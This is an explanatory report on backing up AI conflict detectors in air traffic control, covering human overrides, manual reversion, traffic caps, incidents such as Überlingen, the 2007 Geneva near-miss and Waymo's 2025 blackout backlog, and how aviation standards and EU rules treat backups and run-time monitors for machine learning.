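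A person overriding a system needs time to notice the problem, decide and act. In Tempe, the system's warning left the driver 0.2 seconds, less than a person needs to begin braking. To act sooner, the driver would have had to watch the road and distrust the car before it gave any sign of trouble.

An override control must still work when the automation has failed. At Zurich, the controller directed aircraft mainly by radio, and he was using two frequencies from two desks. A button that rejects a detector's advice is useless if the program that runs it has frozen. Engineers should therefore test the override both in normal operation and with the primary system stopped.

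### Overriding a correct alert

A person who can reject false alerts may also reject real ones. Suppose a controller using the two detectors from the start of this section dismisses 90% of the nuisance alerts and 5% of the real ones. If the controller receives alerts from either detector, he or she dismisses about 2,680 of the 2,977 nuisance alerts but also misses 5 of the 100 conflicts. The two detectors and the controller together then miss about as many conflicts as B does alone.

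The Tupolev's captain had what seemed good reasons to follow the controller rather than TCAS. The controller had spoken first, sounded urgent and mentioned crossing traffic, and the crew had already begun to descend when TCAS commanded a climb. The BFU suggests that the captain may have trusted controllers more than TCAS, or may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite command. The controller then told the crew the Boeing was to their right when it was to their left, so the captain was probably searching the wrong part of the sky. Even a crew looking in the right direction could not have judged height and distance reliably at night, with the aircraft closing at about 710 knots.

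Designers can make such mistakes less harmful without taking away the override. A dismissed alert can stay on the screen in a quieter form and return at full strength if the aircraft keep converging. Zurich's audible alert sounded only once and required no acknowledgement. The system can also make it easier to add protection than to remove it. A controller might accept an alert with one action but have to give a reason for rejecting it, if there is time. TCAS leaves crews so little choice because there is no time for this in the last seconds before a collision.

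People also need to practise applying a priority rule, particularly where long reliance on automation has weakened their manual skills. The Tupolev's pilots had attended a TCAS course but had never practised responding to it in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had done simulator exercises, but none included a controller who contradicted TCAS.

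## Reverting to manual control

When controllers have no automatic backup or no longer trust the one they have, they have to find conflicts themselves. In *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, Pham, Ali and colleagues recommend backing up AI conflict detection with a system that uses a different algorithm or data source, and giving controllers a manual override so they can return to methods without AI. They also warn that controllers who rely too much on AI may turn their attention elsewhere and then need time to rebuild their picture of the traffic.

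A person can take over from a failed detector only if they notice that it has failed, know the current traffic, still have the skill to find conflicts unaided, and can handle the number of aircraft.

### Working without a detector

Without a detector, controllers scan the radar screen and compare flight data. For decades they kept those data on paper strips, one for each aircraft, and wrote in every new level or heading by hand. If two strips show aircraft reaching the same waypoint at the same level a minute or two apart, the controller has found a possible conflict. Electronic strips work the same way, but they may run on the computer that has failed.

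Controllers also reduce their workload by spacing aircraft further apart and cutting traffic. Wider spacing makes it less likely that a misjudged crossing will break the separation minimum. Stopping departures is the safest way to cut traffic, because an aircraft on the ground can wait indefinitely. Neighbouring centres can hold or reroute aircraft that are already flying.

Splitting a sector gives each team fewer aircraft but needs more staff. The Federal Aircraft Accident Board's *Final Report Nr. 2037*, on a 2007 near-miss close to Geneva, describes one team handling four combined sectors, with 18 aircraft on its radio frequency. Four teams would have had four or five aircraft each, but the centre would have needed four times as many people, and aircraft would have changed frequency more often.

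The FAA has three formal states for a facility that has trouble providing its services. ATC Alert means that a problem may affect the services, ATC Limited means that the facility can provide only some of them, and ATC Zero means that it cannot safely provide any. Under ATC Zero, flights that depend on controllers for separation cannot enter the airspace, so they divert or go around it. Aircraft already inside follow their last clearance as far as they can and try to reach someone by radio. They may then land or continue to another airport. Flights that navigate by sight can continue if the weather allows. The Miami and Jacksonville centres declared ATC Zero for about an hour in March 2023 because of a radar problem, and Nashville declared it in January 2026 because a storm kept staff away.

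Losing only the conflict detector would not normally justify ATC Zero, because controllers who still have radar and radio can separate aircraft, though perhaps not as many.

### Five aircraft too many

Suppose a sector receives 60 aircraft an hour, and its controllers can handle only 40 an hour without the detector. Restrictions take 15 minutes to have any effect, because aircraft that are already close keep arriving. The number of excess aircraft that enter is

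E = (λ − μ) × T

where λ is the arrival rate, μ is the manual capacity and T is the delay in hours. Here E is (60 − 40) × 0.25, or five aircraft.

The formula leaves out the aircraft that were already in the sector when the detector failed. If each aircraft spends 15 minutes there, the sector holds 15 at any moment when 60 arrive an hour, but only 10 when 40 arrive an hour. The controllers therefore have five aircraft too many as soon as the detector fails. If aircraft continue to leave at 60 an hour, the number stays at 15 until the restrictions take effect. If controllers have to slow or hold aircraft to keep them apart, and only 40 an hour leave, the number rises to 20.

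Cutting arrivals to 40 an hour would then leave the controllers with 20 aircraft, because as many would enter as leave. To get down to 10 within half an hour, they would need to cut arrivals to 20 an hour. A service that has let excess traffic build up therefore has to restrict arrivals to well below its manual capacity for a time. In 2023 NATS also had to cut traffic sharply while its staff entered flight plans by hand.

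These figures only approximate real capacity. Ten aircraft cruising at different levels may be easier to manage than six that are climbing and descending through each other's levels. A service can measure its manual capacity only by having controllers work representative traffic without the detector.

### Missing what the detector misses

Controllers will start restricting traffic only if they know that the detector has failed. They can learn from a status message that it has stopped completely, but if it is running and misses a conflict, they have to spot that conflict themselves.

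Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of "free flight", a concept in which pilots and controllers share decisions about separation. In the first experiment, a reliable conflict detection aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict manually than with the aid.

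Rovira and Parasuraman (2010), in *Transitioning to Future Air Traffic Management*, gave 12 qualified controllers two kinds of imperfect aid. One caught two-thirds of conflicts and gave no false alarms. The other caught every conflict, but a quarter of its alerts were false. Rovira and Parasuraman reported that controllers detected only 25% of conflicts when the aid missed one and 50% when it gave a false alarm.

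*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a later FAA analysis of the same experiment, is more favourable. It compared the controllers' performance with each aid to their performance without one, using Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. The aid that missed conflicts had almost no effect (a d of 0.07), and the aid that gave false alarms produced a moderate improvement (0.49). The most likely explanation is that the low percentages describe the moments when the aid was wrong, while Cohen's d describes performance more broadly, so an aid can help on average even if it makes its own failures harder to catch.

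Rein and colleagues also looked for the reliability at which an aid begins to help. They combined 34 comparisons from 12 experiments on tasks that included air traffic control, driving and baggage screening, and fitted the line

d = 7.11R − 4.64

where R is the share of cases that the automation got right. The line crosses zero at an R of 0.65, so an aid that is right less than 65% of the time would tend to make people perform worse than they do alone. An earlier analysis by other researchers had put the threshold at 70%.

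The 65% figure is a rough guide at best, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 experiments found that automation made performance worse, and both came from one research group using similar tasks. Without those two, the data would contain no break-even point.

The result also depends on how analysts count safe encounters that the detector correctly ignores. In a set of 100,000 encounters with 100 real conflicts, a detector that never gives an alert is right 99.9% of the time. Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with the conflict probe in ERAM, the American en-route system. The probe, which warns of conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, passed the 65% threshold when they counted every safe encounter it correctly ignored, but not when they counted none. An air traffic service therefore can't use 65% as a standard without first deciding which safe encounters are close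 enough to count.

Light traffic does not necessarily make a missed conflict easier to spot. In *The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection*, Claudatos analysed a NASA simulation with eight retired controllers. They were slowest to detect conflicts when they had few aircraft and automation handled routine tasks. Boredom may be the reason, although eight people are too few to be sure. If the pattern holds, controllers on a quiet night shift have spare capacity for manual work but may take longer to realise that it is needed.

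### Knowing the traffic

Controllers who look for conflicts themselves also learn where the aircraft are and where they are going. NASA tested how much of that knowledge controllers lose when software takes over the search. *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, by Mercer, Gabets and colleagues, describes a May 2015 simulation with eight retired FAA controllers. In one condition, the controllers found and resolved conflicts as they would today. In the other, the screen showed no aircraft until the software detected a conflict. The screen then showed all the traffic, with the conflicting pair highlighted, and the controller had to resolve the conflict.

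Every three minutes, the controllers rated their workload and then answered a yes-or-no question about the traffic. The table shows the average results for two traffic levels over hour-long runs.

| | Software detects conflicts | Controller detects conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, on a scale from 1 to 6 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Questions answered correctly | 72% | 76% |
| Time to give a correct answer | 7.1 seconds | 6.1 seconds |
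| Time from detection to resolution | 45 seconds | 68 seconds |

The differences in workload and answering time were statistically significant, but those in accuracy and resolution time were not. Controllers who had not been watching the traffic needed about a second longer to answer, which Mercer and colleagues concede may have little practical meaning. Surprisingly, controllers resolved conflicts faster on average when they had not searched for them. In an earlier analysis that included 20-minute runs, however, controllers resolved 49% of conflicts within 30 seconds when software did the searching, compared with 59% when they searched themselves.

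The display's design may explain some of this. The screen went blank again once a conflict was resolved, so a controller who had turned an aircraft could not see when to turn it back without switching the display on by hand. Some controllers found this cumbersome, and Mercer and colleagues think it may have encouraged simple altitude changes, which are quicker to give.

The experiment is reassuring about handovers in which software identifies the conflict. It provides little evidence about sudden failures, because the software was available to detect conflicts throughout. A controller who takes over from a failed detector sees a screen full of aircraft with nothing highlighted and has to decide which pairs to check first.

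Automation that both detects and resolves conflicts usually performs better on routine traffic, but people respond better to a failure when the automation only highlights conflicts and they choose the solution themselves. A designer who wants people as the backup may therefore have to give up some routine performance.

### The Geneva near-miss

Controllers can lose track of an aircraft even when the detector is working. In December 2005, Geneva's centre for upper airspace replaced its paper strips with labels on the radar screen. The new system included a tool that checked for conflicts whenever a controller entered a new level for an aircraft.

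On the evening of 8 February 2007, a controller in the last phase of his training was directing the sector, with a supervisor on one side and a coordinator on the other. An Algerian military C-130 was cruising at 25,000 feet. About five minutes before it reached the handover point, the trainee told its crew to contact Marseille, to reduce the load on his radio frequency. He then forgot about the aircraft. Two minutes later, the crew of a Tupolev Tu-154 climbing out of Lyon in the opposite direction called him, and he cleared them to climb to 26,000 feet.

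When he entered the new level, the tool opened a window that warned of a conflict and predicted a passing distance of 0.4 nautical miles. He accepted the warning about a second later without fully taking it in. The window and the warning symbols disappeared, and the system had no way to bring them back. The window had opened at the far right of the screen, while the conflict was developing on the left. The Federal Aircraft Accident Board suggests that he mistook the warning for one about another pair of aircraft that he had already dealt with. The supervisor was checking that other pair, and his screen did not show the new warning.

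The coordinator noticed the problem when he looked back at his radar screen, and called out to the trainee. The trainee first tried to correct it by stopping the Tupolev at 25,000 feet, the C-130's level. The supervisor took over within nine seconds and ordered a climb at the maximum rate, but the crew had already begun to level off. The Tupolev descended steeply and then climbed again. The two aircraft passed 0.4 miles and 100 feet apart.

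The evidence that the trainee relied too heavily on the tool is mixed. The board found that he was not scanning the radar methodically, and under the centre's instructions the tool "shall not be used as the only means of conflict detection". But the board named the cause as a forgotten aircraft, not trust in the tool, and the tool did detect the conflict. Nuisance alerts are not a convincing explanation. The tool had given six alerts in 62 minutes, and neither the trainee nor his supervisor thought the system produced too many.

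The coordinator's actions are good evidence that a person can act as a backup. His screen showed no warning from the tool, but he found the conflict from the radar label. He did so only about a minute before the aircraft passed, because he had been looking up the Tupolev's destination in a book of airport codes. The trainee's first correction also shows how little time there was to rebuild a picture of the traffic. He knew by then that two aircraft were in conflict but still chose the wrong level.

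The board recommended that warnings open near the conflict, appear on both the trainee's and the supervisor's screens, and stay on screen until someone resolves the conflict. These changes would make warnings harder to dismiss by mistake, but they would not help controllers find a conflict that the detector had missed.

### Whether the skill survives

A controller who knows the traffic may still be out of practice at finding conflicts in it. Many American controllers had hardly used the old DARC backup with live traffic, but that does not prove they had lost skill. To prove a loss of skill, researchers have to measure the same controllers' unaided performance before and after they start to use automation.

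In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight growths on the screen during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

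The AI may not have caused the whole fall, because other things changed between the two periods the study compared. The patients were different, and the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that each doctor had built over more than 2,000 examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when no marker appeared on the screen, and a short period of unaided work might correct that.

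The comparison with air traffic is useful because doctors and controllers both still see the same information when the AI is off, so any loss is in what they notice. But it is a loose comparison, since adenomas turn up in about a quarter of examinations and real conflicts are rare, which gives a controller much less practice per hour of unaided work. An air traffic service could run a better version of the study by testing controllers without the detector, on the same simulated traffic, before the detector enters service and every few months afterwards.

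The test should cover more than the ability to judge a pair of aircraft. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) examined whether that ability predicts how people respond when conflict detection automation fails. Participants first judged whether pairs of aircraft were in conflict by comparing when each aircraft would reach the point where their paths crossed. They then supervised automation that detected and resolved some or all of the conflicts. A service could use both tasks, because a controller who can judge every pair correctly may still not check one while the automation appears to be working.

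### Many machines asking for help at once

Human backup can also fail when too many machines need it at once. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, has remote staff who respond to requests from its cars. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for a reply.

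Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests from the cars created a backlog. According to Waymo's filing to California's utilities regulator (2026), some signals had been out since noon, and the cars coped without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual number, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

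Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area, and the company recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, as congestion and other drivers also held cars up. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the remaining cases someone had to retrieve it. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account by the county's transport authority of a hearing in March 2026, reports at least 63 retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled cars exceeds the 829 that drove in the area, and is probably a count of stops. It also reports that at least three of the cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

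A simple model shows why a backlog like this can form quickly. Suppose 800 cars share ten remote workers, who each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in total. If each car normally requests help once every two hours, about seven requests arrive each minute. If a blackout makes each moving car request help once every 20 minutes, the rate jumps to 40 a minute and a queue forms. The queue stops growing only when half the fleet is standing still, waiting for answers, because the 400 cars still moving then generate 20 requests a minute. Each new request then waits 20 minutes for an answer.

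The staffing in this example looks generous on an ordinary day, when cars need help at different times. The blackout was a common cause that made them all need help at once.

Waymo has more remote staff per car than the example's one worker for every 80 cars. Waymo (2026) said in February that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Their workload is unclear, because none of the seven companies that answered questions from Senator Edward Markey disclosed how often its remote staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

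In Fortune (2025), the autonomous-vehicle safety researcher Philip Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. That is a fair description of what happened at the dark signals, since the cars crossed most of them. But the rule that made cars stop and ask was also a design choice. Waymo says it adopted the rule early on, out of caution, and that the rule had worked in smaller outages.

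Waymo has since added an internal alarm for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, so staff can start responding earlier. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send requests less often. Once a queue has formed, reducing requests matters more than an early alarm, but it also removes some of the human checks in the conditions that prompted them.

Air traffic has the same weakness if one AI detector serves many sectors. A centre might have enough spare controllers to help one sector that has lost its detector, but not twenty sectors at once. Waiting is also much less safe for an aircraft than for a car, because an aircraft cannot stop in the air.

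### Drills, manual shifts and traffic caps

Drills can cover all four conditions if they are realistic. A drill that begins by announcing that the detector has failed tests skill and capacity, but not whether anyone would notice the failure. A better drill simulates busy traffic, makes the detector miss a conflict without warning, and records how long the controller takes to find it.

The Geneva near-miss shows the limits of classroom training for rare emergencies. The C-130 crew had learned about TCAS only in theory, because their simulators did not have it, and they followed none of its commands. The Tupolev crew had not been able to practise either, and at times flew against the commands they received. One incident cannot prove that practice would have changed the outcome.

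Scheduled manual work keeps controllers' skills in use on real traffic. Services tend to schedule it at night, when mistakes are less likely to matter, but practising with five aircraft teaches a controller little about handling fifteen. Some researchers propose sharing the traffic instead, with automation handling simple flights while the controller manages the rest. This keeps the controller in practice throughout the day, although an aircraft under human control can come into conflict with one under automatic control.

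Traffic caps directly limit the number of aircraft controllers must handle. Air traffic services already declare a capacity for each sector based on weather, staff and equipment. A detector failure changes the available equipment, so the service should set a lower capacity for manual work in advance.

In the earlier example, the controllers can handle 10 aircraft at a time without the detector. Suppose drills show they can manage 13 for half an hour while restrictions take effect. Each aircraft spends 15 minutes in the sector, so capping traffic at 13 aircraft at a time would allow 52 arrivals an hour instead of 60. That would restrict traffic every busy day to protect against a rare failure. A less restrictive rule would allow 60 an hour while a tested backup detector is running, and 52 whenever maintenance or a fault leaves the controllers as the only backup.

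## What standards require of backups

A backup protects against a detector's failures and can also reduce how much developers have to prove about the detector. Standards for aircraft and cars let developers build two independent components less rigorously than they would have to build one alone, because an error in one causes harm only if the other also fails. This reduction has limits, and regulators have set tighter ones for machine learning.

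### Sharing an assurance level

An assurance level is how rigorously a standard requires a function to be developed and checked, based on how bad its failure would be. Aircraft developers use five levels. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, which usually means losing the aircraft. Level B is for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones, and E for those with no effect on safety.

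SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes ARP4754B, a guideline for aircraft systems, and ARP4761A, its companion on safety assessment. Developers who follow them identify the members that would all have to fail for a particular failure to occur. If those members are independent, developers can choose between two ways of dividing the required development assurance level among them.

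| Worst effect of the failure | One member alone | Two members, equal split | Two members, unequal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | B and B | A and at least C |
| Hazardous | B | C and C | B and at least D |

Suppose a cockpit detector warns pilots of conflicts, and the safety assessment rates a missed conflict as hazardous. An AI detector on its own would need level B. The developers add a conventional detector that uses the closest-approach formula, and the system alerts the pilots when either one detects a conflict. Both detectors would have to miss a conflict for the pilots to get no warning, so each can be level C. Alternatively, the conventional detector can be level B and the AI detector level D.

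This reduction applies only to missed alerts, because a single faulty detector can still cause a false alert, which the other does not prevent. If a false alert only distracts the pilots, level C is probably enough. If the system commands climbs and descents, one wrong command could be hazardous by itself, and the AI detector would need level B whatever backup it had.

The tracker, the display and the logic that combines the alerts also stay at level B, because they serve both detectors and an error in any of them could silence both.

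The developers have to show two kinds of independence. Functional independence means that the members work from different requirements. If both detectors are required to ignore traffic below 500 feet, both will miss a conflict at 400 feet, however different their code is. Item development independence means that the software and hardware differ in design, so the same coding error is unlikely to occur in both. If the developers can show only the second kind, the function stays at level B and only the individual programs and devices get lower levels.

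The developers of the AI detector and its backup would have to check that nobody used the formula to label the training data, that the two programs don't depend on the same software library or processor, and that one power failure can't stop both. They would probably have to treat the aircraft's altitude source as a shared part, since both detectors need it.

Engineers set these splits by judgement rather than calculation. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, an assurance level does not imply a failure rate, so there are no rates to multiply to show that two level C detectors make a level B pair. The guideline therefore avoids the mistake of multiplying miss rates, but gives no measure of how often two members fail together. It protects against shared errors through the minimum level for each member and the analysis of common causes.

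ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has a similar scheme. Its levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest, with ordinary quality management (QM) below them. Developers can split an ASIL D requirement into C and A, B and B, or D and QM. If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, each split adds up to 4, the value of the original level. A carmaker could therefore leave an AI member at QM only if the conventional member met ASIL D by itself. The targets for random hardware failures still apply to the whole function, so the split reduces only the work of preventing design errors.

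### Tighter limits for machine learning

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will not at first accept machine learning at levels A or B. This rules out the equal split for a catastrophic failure, because both members would have to be at level B. Developers could still pair a level A conventional detector with a level C AI detector, but the conventional one would have to meet the full requirement alone. The AI might improve performance, but it wouldn't reduce the certification work.

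Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that EASA allows no reduction just because a machine-learning component is part of a larger system. This could mean only that the component must fully meet the level developers assign it after considering the backup. On a stricter reading, the AI detector would keep the level of the whole function, and even the split into two level C members would be unavailable in Europe. A developer should settle this with EASA before designing around a backup.

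SAE and EUROCAE have worked since 2019 on a joint industry guideline for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides based on the seventh draft, the first issue will have the same ceiling of level C, with the corresponding levels for ground systems. It covers both aircraft and air traffic equipment, but only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and don't change afterwards. It doesn't cover human factors, so developers who rely on a person as the backup will need guidance from elsewhere.

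Publication has been delayed. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December. Reports with supporting information, worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning (where a model learns by trial and error) are due in June 2027.

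The FAA has started from individual projects instead of general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the seven principles of its 2024 *Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance*, none of which requires a backup. The FAA wants developers to use existing safety processes unless these are clearly inadequate, so they can still share assurance levels in the usual way. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. At first, it will approve only learned AI. This makes backups easier to design, because engineers can test a monitor against a detector that will not later develop new errors.

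One early project was a neural network from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, that recommends cruising altitudes. The FAA and Collins agreed on how to show compliance at level D, since the network only gives advice and the pilot decides. The case is a weak precedent for conflict detection because a pilot has time to reject a poor altitude recommendation, whereas a missed alert leaves the pilot with nothing to reject. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project, calls collision avoidance a promising use but notes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

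### EASA's chapter on mitigation

EASA's most direct guidance on backups is a chapter called "AI safety risk mitigation" in Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024. EASA expects that developers will sometimes be unable to explain an AI system's outputs or to show fully that the training process produced a sound model. Mitigation adds a layer of protection against the remaining risk.

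The chapter has two objectives. Under SRM-01, developers decide whether they need this layer, based on how well they have met the objectives on explanation and training, what experience the system has in service, how much authority the AI has, and how critical its function is. Under SRM-02, they put the layer in place. EASA suggests monitoring the AI's output and, if necessary, disabling the AI and recovering through a "traditional backup system". Developers may also let users switch the AI off, so that wrong outputs don't distract them. The safety assessment must also cover the backup, and may require it to be independent of the AI.

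EASA allows mitigation to make up only for gaps in explanation and training evidence. Mitigation can't compensate for a missing safety assessment or weak information security, so developers must still analyze what happens when the detector fails, even if a backup exists.

The chapter requires protection in proportion to the remaining risk, but it sets no time limit for the backup to take over and no schedule for staff to test it. A monitor and backup that took 60 seconds would fit EASA's description but act too late for the 120-second budget from an earlier section. Developers would have to derive a time limit from their own safety assessment.

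Separate objectives, HF-31 to HF-34, cover what users need when the AI fails. The system should diagnose the failure, inform the user, propose a solution such as a backup system or a manual process, help to carry it out, and keep a log. These objectives help when a detector crashes or loses its data, but not when it misses a conflict while running normally.

EASA is more specific about voice interfaces. If a user stops speaking to the AI, the system should offer another means of interaction and confirm that this alternative is working. Muting the AI is not acceptable, because the user still needs the information. It would be sensible to require conflict detectors to confirm that their backup works too. The Zurich controller had no such confirmation before the Überlingen collision.

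### What the 2026 draft changes

Issue 02 covers AI that assists people or works with them under their control. On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to "advanced automation", where the person may be remote or absent. The draft also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge instead of learning from examples. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August.

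Mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, describes two alternatives to having a person watch the system continuously. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system alerts them. Under delegated oversight, developers build an independent system to watch the first one.

Remote oversight is a poor backup for a detector that misses conflicts silently, because the remote person would receive no alert. Delegated oversight could catch such a miss only if the overseeing system were a second conflict detector.

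The draft also introduces credit for a "net safety benefit". According to mefby, developers who show that an AI system makes operations safer overall could reduce its assurance level by one step. EASA would not allow this for the most catastrophic failures, would set a minimum level, and would have a special board judge each case. If developers could add this credit to the credit for a backup, an AI detector in a hazardous function might fall from level B to C and then to D. The final text should rule out combining the two credits, because good average performance is weak evidence of how a detector performs in the encounters in which it needs its backup.

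### Which of these documents are final

Neither version of the concept paper is binding. EASA began turning the guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on the first notice closed in March 2026, and that by 10 September EASA had published neither its responses nor the second notice.

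| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | AI that assists or works with people | Published March 2024, not binding |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds advanced automation | Draft, comments closed August 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | General EU aviation rules for AI | Proposal, responses awaited in September 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Development of machine-learning systems | Draft in late October 2026 |
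| ASTM F3269 | Run-time assurance | Published, revised 2021 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety | Published 2024, contains no requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Successor to TR 5469 | Draft in June 2026 |

Until the EU rules are final, EASA can apply the concept paper's objectives to a particular project by agreement with the developer. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to cover runway overrun warnings and then traffic detection. In a September overview for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) listed guidance and research among its recent work, but no approved system.

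### Run-time assurance and functional safety

ASTM F3269 describes the Simplex design in a form that aircraft developers can follow. The standards body ASTM International published it in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft and widened it in 2021 to aircraft systems in general. The standard uses the term "complex function" for the untrusted part. Developers surround it with an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions, and a switch. They develop these parts as rigorously as the hazard requires, but can develop the complex function less rigorously.

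This resembles the unequal split under ARP4754B. If a missed conflict is hazardous, the monitor, switch and recovery function would be level B and the AI detector could be level D, which is within the limit for machine learning. The arrangement is attractive because engineers already know how to build conventional software to level B. But a monitor has to detect conflicts itself to catch a missed one, so developers would be building a complete level B detector to supervise a level D one.

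ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in functional safety across industries. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build Class I with existing safety standards. For Class II they need additional methods, and for Class III no known set of methods is sufficient. The report also discusses using a conventional system to supervise the AI, limit its outputs or replace it.

TR 5469 also classifies AI by its role. Usage level C covers AI that is not part of a safety function but can change how often that function has to act. An AI medium-term detector fits this description relative to STCA. It runs outside STCA, but STCA has to give the warning when both the detector and the controller miss a conflict. Calling the AI "advisory" would hide this effect.

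A technical report gives information but sets no requirements. The technical specification due to follow, TS 22440, will set them, but it was still a draft in June 2026, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026) from ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. ELISA also listed ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles.

### EU rules on changes to air traffic systems

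ARP4754B applies to aircraft. Ground systems in the EU fall under Regulation 2017/373, which covers any change to an air traffic service's functional system, including its people, procedures and equipment. Replacing a conflict detector and asking controllers to work without one are both such changes.

The provider first notifies its regulator, which decides whether to review the change. If the regulator reviews it, the provider can't put it into service without approval. A provider of air traffic services must also carry out a safety assessment of the change, including its interactions with other systems, how the provider will introduce it, and any planned degraded modes. The assessment must normally predict that the service will be at least as safe as before, and the provider must specify what it will monitor afterwards to confirm that prediction.

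A company that supplies data or equipment services without controlling aircraft carries out a safety support assessment instead. The company shows that its service will behave as specified, but it usually can't judge the risk to aircraft because it doesn't know how controllers will use the service. If such a company provides an AI detector, the provider of air traffic services has to make the safety argument, including the part about the backup.

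The requirement to assess degraded modes applies to manual reversion. A provider that introduced a detector and raised a sector's traffic limit would have to assess what happens if the detector stops while traffic is at the new limit.

The regulation separately requires contingency plans for events that seriously degrade or interrupt a service. The provider has to decide in advance what it will do when a detector fails, but the regulation does not require a second detector. A plan to cut traffic to a level that controllers can handle without the detector could be enough.

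### The AI Act's limited reach

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on automation. Article 15 requires the systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers can achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so the Act accepts backups as one method but does not generally require them.

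These articles don't apply directly to AI in certified aviation products, because aviation is one of the sectors that keep their own safety law under the Act. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components, including rules for air traffic services. NPA 2025-07 is the first step in that process, and the final aviation rules will determine what developers have to do about oversight and backups.

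The Act also lists high-risk uses separately from products. That list includes safety components in road traffic management but does not mention air traffic. An AI tool that controls traffic signals could therefore fall directly under Articles 14 and 15, while one that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts would come under aviation rules.

An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For aviation, these dates matter less than when the EU adopts aviation-specific rules.

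Article 14 could lead a developer to treat a person with a stop button as a sufficient backup. EASA warned the Asian and Pacific regulators that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and advised them to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. For a conflict detector, a drill with full traffic and no detector would answer that question better than a description of the controls.

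### Whether STCA and TCAS count as backups

If an AI medium-term detector misses a conflict, STCA will warn the controller, and if that fails, TCAS will command the pilots. Both systems have prevented collisions, but under a long-standing principle of air traffic safety, they may not be counted as backups when showing that a service is acceptably safe.

EUROCONTROL's advice to leave STCA out of sector capacity calculations follows this principle. ICAO's procedures have a similar rule for airborne collision avoidance. Controllers must separate aircraft with TCAS exactly as they would aircraft without it, and the presence of TCAS may not be a factor in deciding whether an area needs an air traffic service.

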